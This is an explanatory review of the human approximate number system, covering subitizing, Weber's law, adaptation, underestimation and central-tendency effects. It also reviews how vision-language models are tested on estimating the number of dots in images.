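# The approximate number system and number estimation in vision-language models

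## Estimating a number at a glance, in people and in models

The approximate number system (ANS) is the ability to judge roughly how many things are in view without counting them. Adults, infants and many animals have it. Psychologists study it mostly with dots. For example, a screen might show about thirty black dots, scattered at random, and a person has to say how many there are. The person is judging the array's numerosity, which is the number of items as perceived, like the array's colour or width, rather than as a written numeral.

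People recognise up to about four items quickly and almost without error, an ability psychologists call subitizing. They can count a larger group, such as thirty dots, one by one, but this is slow. In *Aging and Visual Counting*, younger adults took about 52 milliseconds longer for each added dot while subitizing, and about 359 milliseconds longer once they switched to counting, at a little over three dots. At the counting rate, thirty dots would take nearly eleven seconds.

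When estimating, a person looks, has an impression of thirty or so, and says "thirty", or perhaps 26 or 35. Looking longer helps little. Participants in *Enumerating the forest before the trees* got about 80% of answers right on an estimation task however briefly the display lasted, whereas they needed 209 milliseconds to name the number of items correctly 75% of the time when there were four. The error in estimates grows roughly in proportion to the number (Weber's law). According to *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel*, estimating and subitizing probably both operate on very small sets, and people normally rely on subitizing because it is more precise.

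### Where the evidence for a number sense comes from

*Psychophysical evidence for the number sense* (Burr, Anobile and Arrighi, 2018) reviews experiments on adults that suggest people perceive number directly, rather than working it out from how densely the dots lie or how much black there is. Some of these experiments use adaptation, the effect that makes things seem to drift right after someone has watched leftward motion. After people look at a cloud of very many dots for half a minute, the next cloud looks less numerous. A sparse cloud has the opposite effect. The change can be as large as a factor of two in each direction.

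Other experiments separate number from density. When experimenters join pairs of dots with lines, twenty dots look like about fifteen, even though the lines add ink. When observers pick the odd patch out of three, with no mention of number, they are six times more sensitive to a change in number than to a change in density and area that keeps number constant. These results are good evidence that people perceive number separately from density in sparse arrays. Past a certain density, the dots become too crowded to pick out and people see a texture, and Burr and colleagues find that perception then follows different laws. *Adaptation biases the parallel perception of subitized numerosities* acknowledges that the wider dispute over whether people sense number directly or derive it from other cues is unresolved.

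Infants cannot report a number, so researchers observe which quantities they match or tell apart. In *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009), newborns matched pictures of 4 to 18 objects with sequences of sounds by number. Cues such as ink or density could not explain this, since sounds have neither. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Animals' sense of number is also approximate. Rats trained to press a lever four times for food pressed between three and seven times, and when the target was 16, they pressed between 12 and 24 times. Invertebrates may be limited to smaller numbers. Researchers long put the limit at four objects, but *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* cites later work that raises it to at least six.

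The remaining evidence comes from people whose languages have few number words. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 speakers of Mundurukú, a language of Brazil with number words only up to five. Speakers used even these words loosely. They applied the word for five, which translates as "one hand" or "a handful", to anything from five to nine dots, and chose it on only 28% of trials with exactly five. Yet when asked to point to the larger of two sets of 20 to 80 dots, every group did far better than chance, and even the youngest children were right 70.5% of the time. Mundurukú speakers did much worse than French controls at exact subtraction, such as saying how many dots remain when four leave a set of six, although the answer was a number they could name.

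*Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running debate over how far language, culture and test design each account for such failures. That debate is about exact number. The Mundurukú results on approximate number are much harder to explain by vocabulary, because the sets were many times larger than any number the speakers had a word for.

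### From an image to a number word

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text; some papers call it a "multimodal large language model". If it is given the thirty dots and asked "How many objects are in this image?", it will produce a number. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 synthetic images and traced number information through the stages between image and answer. LLaVA-1.5, one of the older models tested, is simple enough to serve as an illustration.

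The model first shrinks the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vision encoder, a stack of layers, then repeatedly mixes information between patches, so that each patch's vector also reflects what is in the others. In LLaVA, a small network then converts the patch vectors into the format the language model uses for words. Other designs connect the encoder and the language model more tightly. Qwen3-VL, for example, also feeds visual features from several depths of the encoder into matching layers of the language model. Finally, the language model processes the converted patches together with the question and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It outputs one token and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

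The dots in an image do not line up with the patches. In the basic version of Fu and colleagues' images, the dots are 50 pixels wide on a canvas of 1,024, so after shrinking they measure about 16 pixels, slightly more than a patch, and most of them straddle two or four patches. No stage in this pipeline is dedicated to counting, and the model produces the word "thirty" the same way it would produce "apple". It is harder to say whether that holds for closed commercial models. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025), in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, point out that the developers of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro had not revealed how those systems work internally, including whether they contain special modules for particular tasks.

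It also matters whether a model writes anything before it answers. Instruct models answer at once, while thinking models have been further trained, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of reasoning first. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) classify GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 as instruct models, and o4-mini and GLM-4.6V as thinking models.

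Users do not always see a model's reasoning. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a single number and nothing else. The two Qwen models used no hidden reasoning, while Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden tokens per answer, and 3,146 when the image held 150 dots. This complicates comparison with people, because an experimenter can stop a person from counting by removing the dots after a fraction of a second, but a model keeps the image while it generates text. A bare "30" from a thinking model may therefore be an estimate or the result of a count, and readers cannot tell which from the answer alone.

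### Three ways of asking

In an estimation task, the observer sees one array and says how many items it holds. Jia and colleagues use typical dot arrays, in which 1 to 60 black discs appear on a white background in a near-regular grid, at random or in clusters, and the observer answers with a number. The task requires both a sense of quantity and a way to attach number words to it, and an observer could make errors in either.

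In a comparison task, the observer picks the larger of two sets, which requires no number words. da Silva Sinha and colleagues gave a standard computer version to twelve speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words, and eleven speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. In each trial, 5 to 21 blue dots and 5 to 21 yellow dots appeared together for 600 milliseconds, and participants pressed a button to choose the more numerous colour. The ratio of the larger set to the smaller ranged from 1.14 to 2.39, and ratios closer to 1 make the choice harder. The two groups performed comparably, though with so few people in each, only a large difference would have shown up.

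In a proportion task, the observer sees a mix of items and estimates what share of them are of one kind. Montero and colleagues showed people and models images of 100 shapes, a mix of black squares and white circles, and asked them to choose the approximate percentage of squares from a list of ranges (11%–20%, 21%–30% and so on). Because the total was always 100, the number of squares was also the percentage. An observer could therefore choose the right range either by estimating the number of squares alone or by comparing squares with circles, and we can't tell from the answer which method they used.

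For estimation and proportion tasks there is a simple way to summarise how closely answers follow the truth. Plot the answers against the true values and fit a straight line:

average answer = a + b × true value

The response slope, b, is the amount by which the average answer rises when the true value rises by one. Perfect answers give a slope of 1, and answers that don't change with the true value give a slope of 0. If an observer's average answer is 30 for twenty dots, 35 for thirty and 40 for forty, the slope is 0.5, so the answers rise only half as much as they should. Slopes below 1 are common in people, whose estimates drift toward the middle of the range they see. A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone who always answers ten too high also has a slope of 1.

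### Why the share of exact answers is not enough

Most tests of counting in AI models report exact-match accuracy, the percentage of answers that equal the true number, which discards most of the evidence about estimation. Suppose three observers each see four different arrays of thirty dots. The first estimates, answering 26, 33, 28 and 35. The second counts but misses one dot each time, so it always answers 29. The third answers 50 for every array it sees, however many dots there are. All three score zero, even though only the first is estimating.

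Distinguishing counting, subitizing and estimation requires knowing the size, spread and direction of the errors. According to Testolin and colleagues, perfect answers over the whole range would suggest counting, while perfect answers for small sets only would suggest subitizing or, as in young children, a counting routine that is still incomplete. Errors that centre on the true number would point to estimation, but whether they grow with the number, as human errors do, is a separate question. Testolin and colleagues also divide each error by the true number before averaging, since a miss of three is proportionally much larger with five objects than with fifty.

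In Fu and colleagues' results, the comparison between models depends on the measure. Two of the open models they tested, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B, chose the right number for 77.2% and 77.7% of images. When they were wrong, InternVL3-8B missed by 18.5 on average and Qwen3-VL-4B by 25.0. As a fraction of the true number, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.36, so Qwen's larger misses probably fell on larger arrays. The weaker models behaved more like an observer who always says 50. They repeated a few answers regardless of the image and still averaged 21% correct.

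These models chose from a list of options, which affects how to interpret both figures. Chance performance was 8.34%, or about one in twelve, which suggests that the options were the benchmark's twelve set sizes: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. If so, an observer who sees 29 dots and thinks "about 33" will pick 29 and earn an exact match, and the smallest possible miss on that array is eleven. A good estimator could score very well without knowing any exact number. High exact-match accuracy is therefore weak evidence of counting when the options lie far apart, and low accuracy is also weak evidence of estimating.

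Noise alone would produce errors in both directions, so it does not explain why all nine models tested by Jia and colleagues mostly answered too low once arrays grew too large for a model to answer exactly. The best models are also difficult to study because they make hardly any errors on arrays of ordinary size. In a subset of the dot images with up to 60 dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96% of the time. Jia and colleagues had to go up to 200 dots to find where these two break down. They put the limit of reliable exact answers, meaning at least 80% correct, at about 150 dots for both models and at three for Grok 4.20.

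## How human errors grow with number

When a person estimates many arrays of 30 dots, seeing each for a fraction of a second, the answers scatter around an average. For arrays of 60 dots, they scatter about twice as widely. According to Weber's law, uncertainty about a number grows in proportion to the number. People can therefore tell 100 dots from 200 about as easily as 10 from 20, although the gap is ten times as large.

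### The standard model

In the usual mathematical version of the law, a person's internal estimate of an array of n items varies from one viewing to the next, following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean n and standard deviation w × n, where w is the person's Weber fraction. A smaller w means more precise estimates. If w is 0.14, estimates of 30 dots have a standard deviation of 4.2, so about two-thirds of them fall between 26 and 34. For 300 dots, the standard deviation is 42.

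The same assumption predicts how often a person will pick the larger of two sets. Call the numbers n1 and n2, with n2 the larger. Each set produces its own estimate, and the person chooses the set with the higher one. The difference between two independent Gaussian estimates is also Gaussian. Its mean is n2 − n1. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, w²n1² + w²n2², so its standard deviation is w × √(n1² + n2²). The person chooses correctly whenever the difference comes out above zero, which happens with probability

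P(correct) = Φ( |n1 − n2| / (w × √(n1² + n2²)) )

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. When the two numbers are equal, z is 0 and Φ(z) is 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing.

When a person with w = 0.14 compares 7 dots with 8, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.14 × √(49 + 64), or about 1.49. Dividing the actual difference of 1 by 1.49 gives a z of 0.67, and Φ(0.67) is about 0.75, so the person should be right about 75% of the time. For 70 dots against 80, the difference and its standard deviation are both ten times larger, so z and the predicted accuracy stay the same. Predicted accuracy is about 68% for 10 against 11 and over 99% for 50 against 100.

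A rival version of the model changes the scale and keeps the noise constant. The internal estimate is centred on the logarithm of n, with the same standard deviation, σ, for every number. Large numbers are harder to tell apart because they lie closer together on the logarithmic scale, where the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200. The chance of a correct comparison becomes

P(correct) = Φ( |ln n1 − ln n2| / (σ × √2) )

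The two formulas look different but give almost the same answers. Near any number n, a small step of size s on the logarithmic scale corresponds to about s × n items, so constant noise on that scale amounts to noise proportional to n. With w and σ both at 0.14, the predictions are:

| Sets compared | Linear scale, growing noise | Logarithmic scale, constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 74.9% | 75.0% |
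| 70 and 80 | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| 10 and 11 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 50 and 100 | 99.93% | 99.98% |

No realistic experiment could separate these columns by counting right answers, but response times provide more information. *Untangling the Visual Coherence Effect of Numerosity Perception Throughout Development* (Qu, Sheng and Wang, 2025) describes earlier work in which Ratcliff and McKoon fitted models to accuracy and response times together. The logarithmic model fitted better when the two sets appeared side by side, and the linear model when blue and yellow dots were mixed in one array. The best model may therefore depend on the task, and evidence for Weber's law does not settle which scale the brain uses.

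### Measuring the Weber fraction

To measure w, experimenters give a person many comparisons at different ratios and find the value that best fits the share of correct answers. Halberda and Feigenson (2008), in *Developmental Change in the Acuity of the "Number Sense"*, found an average w of about 0.53 at age three, 0.38 at four, 0.23 at five, 0.18 at six and 0.11 in adults. By the formula above, a typical three-year-old would be right 57% of the time when comparing 7 items with 8, and a typical adult about 80%.

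*Individual differences in non-verbal number acuity correlate with maths achievement* (Halberda, Mazzocco and Feigenson, 2008) also gives an average adult Weber fraction of about 0.11. Qu and colleagues put the usual range for young adults at 0.13 to 0.31, which corresponds to accuracy from 77% down to 62% when comparing 7 items with 8.

Some of that variation comes from the test. Because w depends only on accuracy, a person who hurries gets a worse score than an equally able person who takes more time. Longer displays make estimates more precise. The same person can also get quite different values when repeating the same task. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people's judgements became noisier when the numbers came from a wider range, although the noise grew less than proportionally to the width. This relation differed between estimating and comparing. A Weber fraction therefore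 describes a person doing a particular task, so values from experiments with different ranges or display times are not directly comparable.

Errors grow in a similar way for estimates and actions. Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999), in *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, showed adults a numeral between 7 and 25 and asked them to press a key that many times, too fast to count the presses silently. In another task, the adults watched a rapid series of flashes and said how many there had been. In both tasks, the standard deviation of the responses grew roughly in proportion to their mean, a pattern psychologists call scalar variability. The rats in the lever-pressing experiments behaved similarly.

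Human errors grow with number, but only approximately in proportion to it, and the approximation holds better in some experiments than in others. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2021) reanalyzed data from two studies that researchers often cite as model cases, and found that the spread of estimates grew more slowly than the mean in both.

Weber's law also stops holding when dots get very crowded. Burr (2026), in *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?*, reviews experiments that measured the smallest difference in number people could detect across a wide range of densities. At moderate densities, this difference grew in proportion to the number of dots, as Weber's law predicts. At high densities, it grew only with the square root of the number, so quadrupling the dots only doubled the detectable difference. When people looked straight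 at the array, the change came at about 2.3 dots per square degree of visual angle (a degree is roughly the width of a little fingernail at arm's length). When the array was 15 degrees from the centre of gaze, where vision is coarser, the change came at only 0.5 dots per square degree. Burr's explanation is that people can no longer pick out separate items at these densities and judge the texture instead.

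### Underestimation and calibration

People's average answers are also wrong, usually on the low side. Krueger (1972), in *Perceived Numerosity*, was among the first to measure how estimates of large arrays fall short of the true number. Researchers often describe the shortfall with a power function:

average answer = a × n^b

with b below 1. If b is 0.85, for instance, doubling the number of dots raises the average answer by only 80%, so estimates fall further behind as arrays grow. With brief displays, averages keep up with the truth until about twenty items. The pull toward the middle of a range also lowers estimates of its largest arrays, but people underestimate large arrays even without a familiar range to pull them.

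People commonly underestimate number, but Van den Berg, Lindskog and colleagues (2017) note that they overestimate in some contexts. *Phenomenology, Quantity, and Numerosity* describes a 1924 thesis by De Marchi, who observed that individuals who tend to guess low keep doing so over time, as do those who tend to guess high.

A comparison task would not reveal this underestimation, because someone who estimates every array at two-thirds of its true size can still tell which of two arrays is larger. The error could therefore come from attaching the wrong number words to a good impression of quantity. Izard and Dehaene (2008) tested this in *Calibrating the Mental Number Line*. Adults first estimated arrays of dots and answered too low. The experimenters then showed them an example array and told them that it held 30 dots. This was true for some participants, but for others the array held 25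 or 39.

Seeing this one example a few times shifted people's estimates across the whole range, including numbers far from 30. People who had seen 25 dots labelled "30" gave higher answers afterwards, and people who had seen 39 dots with the same label gave lower ones. The false labels could hardly have changed how the eye and brain registered the later arrays, so much of the usual underestimation must arise when people convert an impression into a number word. These results are averages, and for individual people a reference often shifts one part of the range more than another.

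Other explanations put the loss earlier, in perception. Qu and colleagues describe a model in which the brain receives information about number at a limited rate and encodes small numbers more faithfully because it encounters them more often. People should then underestimate more when they have gathered less information, and lowering the contrast of an array did make them underestimate more. Perceptual loss and poor calibration can both contribute to an error, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from a single estimate.

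### Strategies in a tenth of a second

If brief displays prevent counting and other deliberate strategies, the pattern of errors reflects how the senses represent number. *Decision-level processes in rapid numerosity estimation* (Solstad, Kaspersen and Romijn, 2026) examined whether brief displays do prevent these strategies. Participants estimated the number of dots in patterns shown for 100 milliseconds, followed by a mask, an image meant to erase any lingering trace of the dots.

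In interviews, participants said that they still had a visual memory of the pattern, which they used to compare it with patterns they had already estimated, count dots, and roughly add or multiply groups. Multiple-choice surveys showed that the reported strategies varied systematically with the number of dots, the response time and the estimate.

Solstad and colleagues then ran experiments with preregistered predictions. Giving people labelled arrays to compare with changed both the size and the spread of their estimates, which extends the calibration result. Counting from memory widened the range over which people could answer exactly. Splitting the pattern into parts produced a bias involving prime numbers, probably because someone who sees four groups of about seven will answer 28, while 29 dots can't be split into equal groups except as single dots.

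First guesses also seem to matter. *How AI Counts Things* quotes one participant: "I can't get away from my start-guess at thirty-four." The essay connects this to anchoring and adjustment, a 1970s theory that people start from an initial number and move too little away from it, and to the habit of answering in round numbers. The connection is plausible, but one remark is weak evidence of how often people cling to a first guess, and 34 is not a round number. The processes Solstad and colleagues confirmed by experiment were comparing, partitioning and counting.

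*Comparative judgements and higher cognitive processes in human numerosity estimation*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, concludes that several supposed signatures of a specialised number sense probably come from general thinking. The published version is more cautious and calls for models that combine such strategies with sensory representations. That seems the better reading, because infants and rats don't multiply groups of dots, yet their judgements are still approximate and become less exact with larger numbers. But an adult's estimates can show Weber-like errors for more than one reason, even when the display lasts only a tenth of a second.

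### How size, spacing and grouping change the answer

Two arrays with the same number of dots can look unequal in number. When people compare two sets, they make more mistakes if the set with fewer dots has the larger total dot area. *Perceived clusters may not explain people's judgments of approximate numerosity* (Marupudi, Varma and Rao, 2025) also lists density and the convex hull (the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the whole array) among the features that interfere with judgements of number.

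Marupudi and colleagues studied spacing by showing students arrays of 10 to 40 dots, either clumped together or spread out. They analysed answers from 306 students. In comparisons where both sides had the same number of dots but one was clumped and the other spread out, students chose the spread-out side 63% of the time. Spacing made little difference when students saw one array and typed a number.

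The students also outlined the clusters they saw, but the number of clusters did not predict their judgements, which is evidence against the idea that people estimate by dividing an array into clusters. The experiment is a weaker test of judgements at a glance, because students had up to seven seconds per array, enough to count ten or fifteen dots at the speeds in *Aging and Visual Counting*.

In *Groupitizing*, the arrays appeared only briefly and held 5 to 15 items. Arranging the items into two to four groups, each small enough to subitize, did not measurably change the average estimate. Grouping has a much clearer effect when it makes separate items look like one object. The clearest case is that dots look less numerous when lines join them in pairs, which Franconeri and colleagues and He and colleagues reported independently in 2009. Qu and colleagues add that illusory lines are enough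 to produce this effect and that small gaps in real lines abolish it, so it seems to depend on whether the visual system treats two dots as one object.

People may see a display as slightly less numerous when its items look as if they could belong together. In *Part–whole effects in visual number estimation*, 172 people compared displays of separate pieces. They judged the display whose pieces could have fitted together into wholes less numerous on 51.5% of trials, a shift in apparent number of less than 1%, even though the instructions made clear that each piece counted separately.

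An array looks more numerous when its items share a colour or an orientation than when they vary. People may have learned that large sets in nature, such as flocks of birds, tend to look uniform, and so lean toward judging the uniform array larger before weighing any evidence. Alternatively, uniform items might be easier to take in, so that evidence of number builds up faster.

Qu and colleagues used a drift diffusion model to test whether the bias comes from a prior leaning towards one answer or from faster intake of evidence. In this model, noisy evidence adds up until the total reaches one of two limits, which settles the decision. A prior leaning would change where the total starts, while faster intake would change how quickly it grows. In data from people aged 5 to 30, uniformity of colour changed only the speed, and the effect grew with age. The bias therefore arises while people gather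 evidence and is unlikely to be just a habit of answering.

### Is number sensed directly?

These biases could mean either that people sense number itself, with some interference from other features, or that they sense area, density and size and work out number from those. Leibovich, Katzin and colleagues (2017) argued for the second view in *From "Sense of Number" to "Sense of Magnitude"*. They proposed that people begin with a general sense of amount and learn through experience how amount relates to number.

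Their case rests partly on the fact that no experiment can present two arrays that differ only in number. Twenty dots have twice the total area of ten dots of the same size, so an observer could choose correctly by judging area alone. Halving the area of each of the twenty dots removes that clue but introduces another, because the individual dots are now smaller. The twenty dots are also denser if both arrays fill the same region, and they cover a larger region if the density is equal.

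Defenders of direct perception reply that experimenters can vary which clue goes with the larger number. If the larger set only sometimes has more area, an observer who relied on area would often be wrong. Marupudi and colleagues cite several studies in which people remained sensitive to number even when many other features suggested the opposite answer. The effect of joining dots with lines is also hard for the indirect view to explain, because the lines add ink.

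Burr cites evidence that doesn't depend on what people choose to report. Pupils constrict when someone looks at white dots and widen for black ones. With brightness held equal, this response was stronger for 24 separate dots than for 18, and it weakened when lines joined the dots. Brain recordings show responses to number as early as 75 milliseconds after an array appears. Researchers have also found cells tuned to number in monkeys with no training in number tasks and in newly hatched chicks with no visual experience. This is hard to explain if animals have to learn number from its relation to area or density.

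Density remains the strongest alternative to number as the basis for these judgments. Durgin, Suero Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Texture density discrimination is more precise than number discrimination*, challenge the claim that people judge number more precisely than density in sparse arrays. They argue that earlier experimenters often calculated density from the region they intended to fill, which differed somewhat from the region the dots actually filled, and that this error made people look worse at judging density than they were. If they are right, greater precision for number is no longer evidence that number is more basic than density, although the results with connecting lines and pupils would stand.

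The main objection to the evidence from adaptation also concerns density, since people might adapt to the texture of the dots rather than their number. Burr answers that seeing a series of flashes in one place, or tapping with a hidden hand, also changes the apparent number of dots in a later array. Neither the flashes nor the tapping has a dot texture, and dot density cannot explain why tapping affects vision.

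Yousif and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024. Their "old news" hypothesis holds that the visual system filters out dots that appear where other dots have just been, so the new array looks sparser without any change in a sense of number. Such filtering could only lower apparent number, so the hypothesis predicts no effect when people look at a sparse array first, whereas adaptation to number predicts that the next array will look more numerous.

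Benedetto, Anobile and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation acts directly on the sensory representation of numerosity*, tested that prediction on 30 people who did not know the purpose of the experiment. Participants looked at either 6 or 24 dots above the centre of the screen for five seconds. Then 12 dots appeared in the same place, with a second array below, and participants chose the more numerous array. Without adaptation, a second array of 11.9 dots looked equal to the 12. After participants had viewed 24 dots, the matching number fell to 9.9, a drop of about 17%. After they had viewed 6 dots, it rose to 12.8, an increase of about 8%, and 24 of the 30 participants shifted in that direction.

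A shift of 8% is small enough to come from a habit such as answering "more" when in doubt, so participants also reported whether they felt confident. Confidence should be lowest when the two arrays look equal. If adaptation changes what people see, the point of lowest confidence should move along with the point at which the arrays appear to match, whereas a habit of answering should not move it. Both the point of lowest confidence and the point of slowest response moved. In an earlier experiment, using rewards to bias answers shifted people's choices but not their confidence.

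These results are strong evidence against the old-news account, at least as a complete explanation. Burr co-wrote the study and helped to propose number adaptation, but other groups have also found the increase after sparse arrays. In 2025, Yousif and Clarke accepted that people perceive number directly and denied only that this perception adapts.

Even a direct sense of number would depend on which items get through earlier stages of vision, and some may not. In redundancy masking, people who see a row of identical items away from the centre of gaze report fewer than are there, sometimes even when there are only three. They miss more when the row points toward the centre of gaze than when it runs at right angles to that direction. In *Redundancy masking explains underestimation and the radial-tangential anisotropy of numerosity perception*, L-Miao, Turkmen and Sayim (2026) built arrays of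 roughly 9 to 30 discs from such rows of three and asked people which of two arrays held more. Arrays whose rows pointed toward the centre consistently looked less numerous, just as single rows did.

L-Miao and colleagues suggest that redundancy masking may be the main cause of underestimation. Their comparison shows that one arrangement looks less numerous than another, but not how much either is underestimated, so it can't establish how much of the usual underestimation comes from masking. Masking also wouldn't explain why a false label on a single array raises or lowers estimates of all the others.

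## Why human estimates are pulled toward the middle of a range

When an experiment mixes arrays with different numbers of dots, people tend to overestimate the smallest arrays and underestimate the largest. Psychologists call this regression toward the middle, or the central tendency of judgement. Unlike ordinary underestimation, it depends on the other arrays in the experiment. An array of 40 dots should get higher estimates when the arrays range from 30 to 90 dots than when they range from 10 to 50.

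### From indifference points to a central tendency

Researchers first found the effect in judgements of time. In the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Karl von Vierordt observed that when people reproduce time intervals, they make short ones too long and long ones too short. They show no consistent error at an interval in between, called the indifference point. Several researchers thought this point was a fixed property of the time sense and tried to link it to the pulse, breathing or the swing of a leg.

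Hollingworth (1910; reprinted in *Experimental Studies in Judgment*, 1913) argued in *Central Tendency of Judgment* that the indifference point has no fixed value and falls near the middle of whatever range the experimenter uses. Hollingworth had already found this for arm movements, where people made no sizeable consistent error when they judged a movement that was not part of a series. But people who reproduce many movements might just fall into the habit of making medium-sized ones, so the 1910 paper used a task with no movement to reproduce.

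Hollingworth had ten students look at a cardboard square for five seconds, wait five seconds, and then choose the matching size from 30 squares on a wall. Each series used five sizes. From one series to the next, Hollingworth dropped the smallest square and added a larger one, so a 7 cm square went from being the largest in its series to being the smallest. Students' matches for it were on average 0.21 cm too small when it was the largest and 0.31 cm too large when it was the smallest. In a second experiment, Hollingworth kept the small squares and added larger ones, and the error for a 5 cm square rose from 0.08 cm too large to 1.08 cm too large. Students overestimated most squares regardless of the series, which partly hides the pull toward the middle, but a fixed fault of the eye could not produce errors that change with the range.

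### The pull in judgements of number

Much of the evidence for this pull in number estimates comes from the number-line task. A participant sees a line with one dot at its left end and, say, 100 dots at its right end, and marks where a new array of dots belongs. In *Linear mapping of numbers onto space requires attention*, Anobile, Cicchini and Burr (2012) gave this task to four adults, one of them an author, using lines that ended at 10, 30 or 100 dots. Each array appeared for 240 milliseconds.

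When participants attended only to the dots, they placed arrays almost exactly in proportion to the number of dots. When they also had to judge a pattern of coloured squares, their placements followed a curve that rose steeply and then flattened. The curve bent by a similar amount on all three lines, so the error depended on where a number fell within the range and not only on the number itself.

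Young children and Mundurukú adults produce similar curves, which many researchers had explained by a logarithmic scale in the brain. Anobile and colleagues showed that a pull toward the middle could produce nearly the same curve. By Weber's law, impressions of large arrays are noisier, so people should rely more on the middle of the range when judging large arrays. Their estimates for large arrays would then shift down a lot, while those for small arrays would shift up only a little. A model based on this idea accounted for 97% of the variance, but the logarithmic model also fitted well, so the researchers could not tell from the shape of the curve which explanation was right.

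The order of the arrays gave a better test of whether the brain applies a fixed logarithmic scale, because under such a scale the previous array should not affect the current answer. Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2014), in *Compressive mapping of number to space reflects dynamic encoding mechanisms*, found that it does. Outside the subitizing range, each extra dot in the previous array raised the current answer by about 0.08 dots when five adults gave the dots their full attention, and by about 0.12 when they did a second task at the same time. At those rates, an answer would be about five or seven dots higher after an array of 80 than after an array of 20. The next array had no effect, which makes a statistical artefact unlikely. Data from 68 schoolchildren aged 8 to 11 showed the same dependence on the previous array.

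The influence of the previous trial can by itself pull answers toward the middle. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of the current number (88%) and the previous answer (12%). Because the arrays come in random order, the previous answers average close to the middle of the range. The average answer to a given number is then 0.88 times that number plus 0.12 times the middle, so the slope of answers against true numbers is 0.88.

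However, previous arrays cannot be the whole cause. In *Dynamics and development in number-to-space mapping*, Kim and Opfer (2018) looked at each participant's first answer, which no earlier array could have influenced, and found strongly curved placements in both adults and children. They concluded that the curve comes from a logarithmic scale and that experience with earlier arrays may help straighten it.

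Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding*, offered another explanation. Participants see the line before any dots, so they know where its middle is and may place their answers nearer to it when unsure. In the study, 78 students each placed nine arrays of dots on a line from 1 to 30. Their placements were strongly curved on the first trial and much straighter by the ninth, as in Kim and Opfer's data. The placements also varied most from person to person on the first trial, and across the nine trials the curve was strongest when the placements were most scattered (a correlation of 0.85). This link would be expected if uncertainty draws answers toward the middle, but a fixed logarithmic scale does not explain it.

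The researchers then repeated the task with colour, asking participants to mark where a coloured patch belonged on a line from peach to yellow-green. When patches near the green end were speckled with random colour, 45 students produced the same kind of curve as for number. The curve bent the opposite way for another 45 students, who saw the heaviest speckling at the peach end. A logarithmic scale for colour could not explain both curves, so uneven noise must be able to bend the answers by itself.

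That result shows that the curve can be explained without a logarithmic internal scale, but it does not rule one out. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* fitted models that combine a noisy internal scale with knowledge of the range. For an estimated 88% of people in its dot-estimation task, a logarithmic scale fitted better than a linear one, so both explanations may hold.

The pull can also be weak or absent. Adults placed written numerals on the line almost linearly, even on the first trial, and students in Candia, Deprez and colleagues (2015), *Fast or Slow?*, placed dots in proportion to their number when they answered slowly.

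### The Bayesian observer

The Bayesian account describes how an observer should combine a noisy impression of a number with some knowledge of the range, called a prior. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely in an experiment, so the numbers average 50 with a standard deviation of about 29. The algebra is simpler if the prior is treated as a bell curve with mean μ = 50 and standard deviation τ = 29. An array of n dots produces an impression m, which varies around n with standard deviation σ. In this example σ is 15 for every array, although in people it grows with n.

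Bayes' rule says that the plausibility of each possible number n, given the impression m, is proportional to the prior for n times the chance that n dots would produce m:

plausibility of n ∝ exp(−(n − μ)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(m − n)² / 2σ²)

The most plausible n is the one that makes the sum of the two squared terms smallest. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

(m − n) / σ² = (n − μ) / τ²

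and solving for n gives the observer's answer:

answer = k × m + (1 − k) × μ, where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The answer is therefore a weighted average of the impression and the middle of the range. The weight on the impression, k, is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. With the numbers above, k is 841 / (841 + 225), or about 0.79. Because impressions of an array average out to its true number, k is also the response slope. An array of 90 gets an average answer of 50 + 0.79 × 40, or about 82, and an array of 10 gets about 18.

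It may seem odd that a sensible observer would be wrong on average about nearly every array. But the same weighting that biases the answers also shrinks their scatter, from 15 to 0.79 × 15, or about 11.8. Averaged over the whole range, the squared error is

(1 − k)² × τ² + k² × σ²

where the first term comes from the bias and the second from the scatter. An observer who reported the raw impression (k = 1) would have an average squared error of 225, or a typical error of 15. With k at 0.79, the two terms are about 37 and 140, and the typical error falls to 13.3. No other value of k does better.

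Using the prior reduces the observer's typical error on most arrays but increases it on a few. The error drops from 15 to 11.8 for an array of 50 and to 14.5 for an array of 90, but rises to 15.9 for an array of 100. The benefit also depends on how noisy the impressions are. With noise of 5 instead of 15, the slope would be 0.97 and the typical error would fall by less than 2%, so a precise observer has little reason to use the prior.

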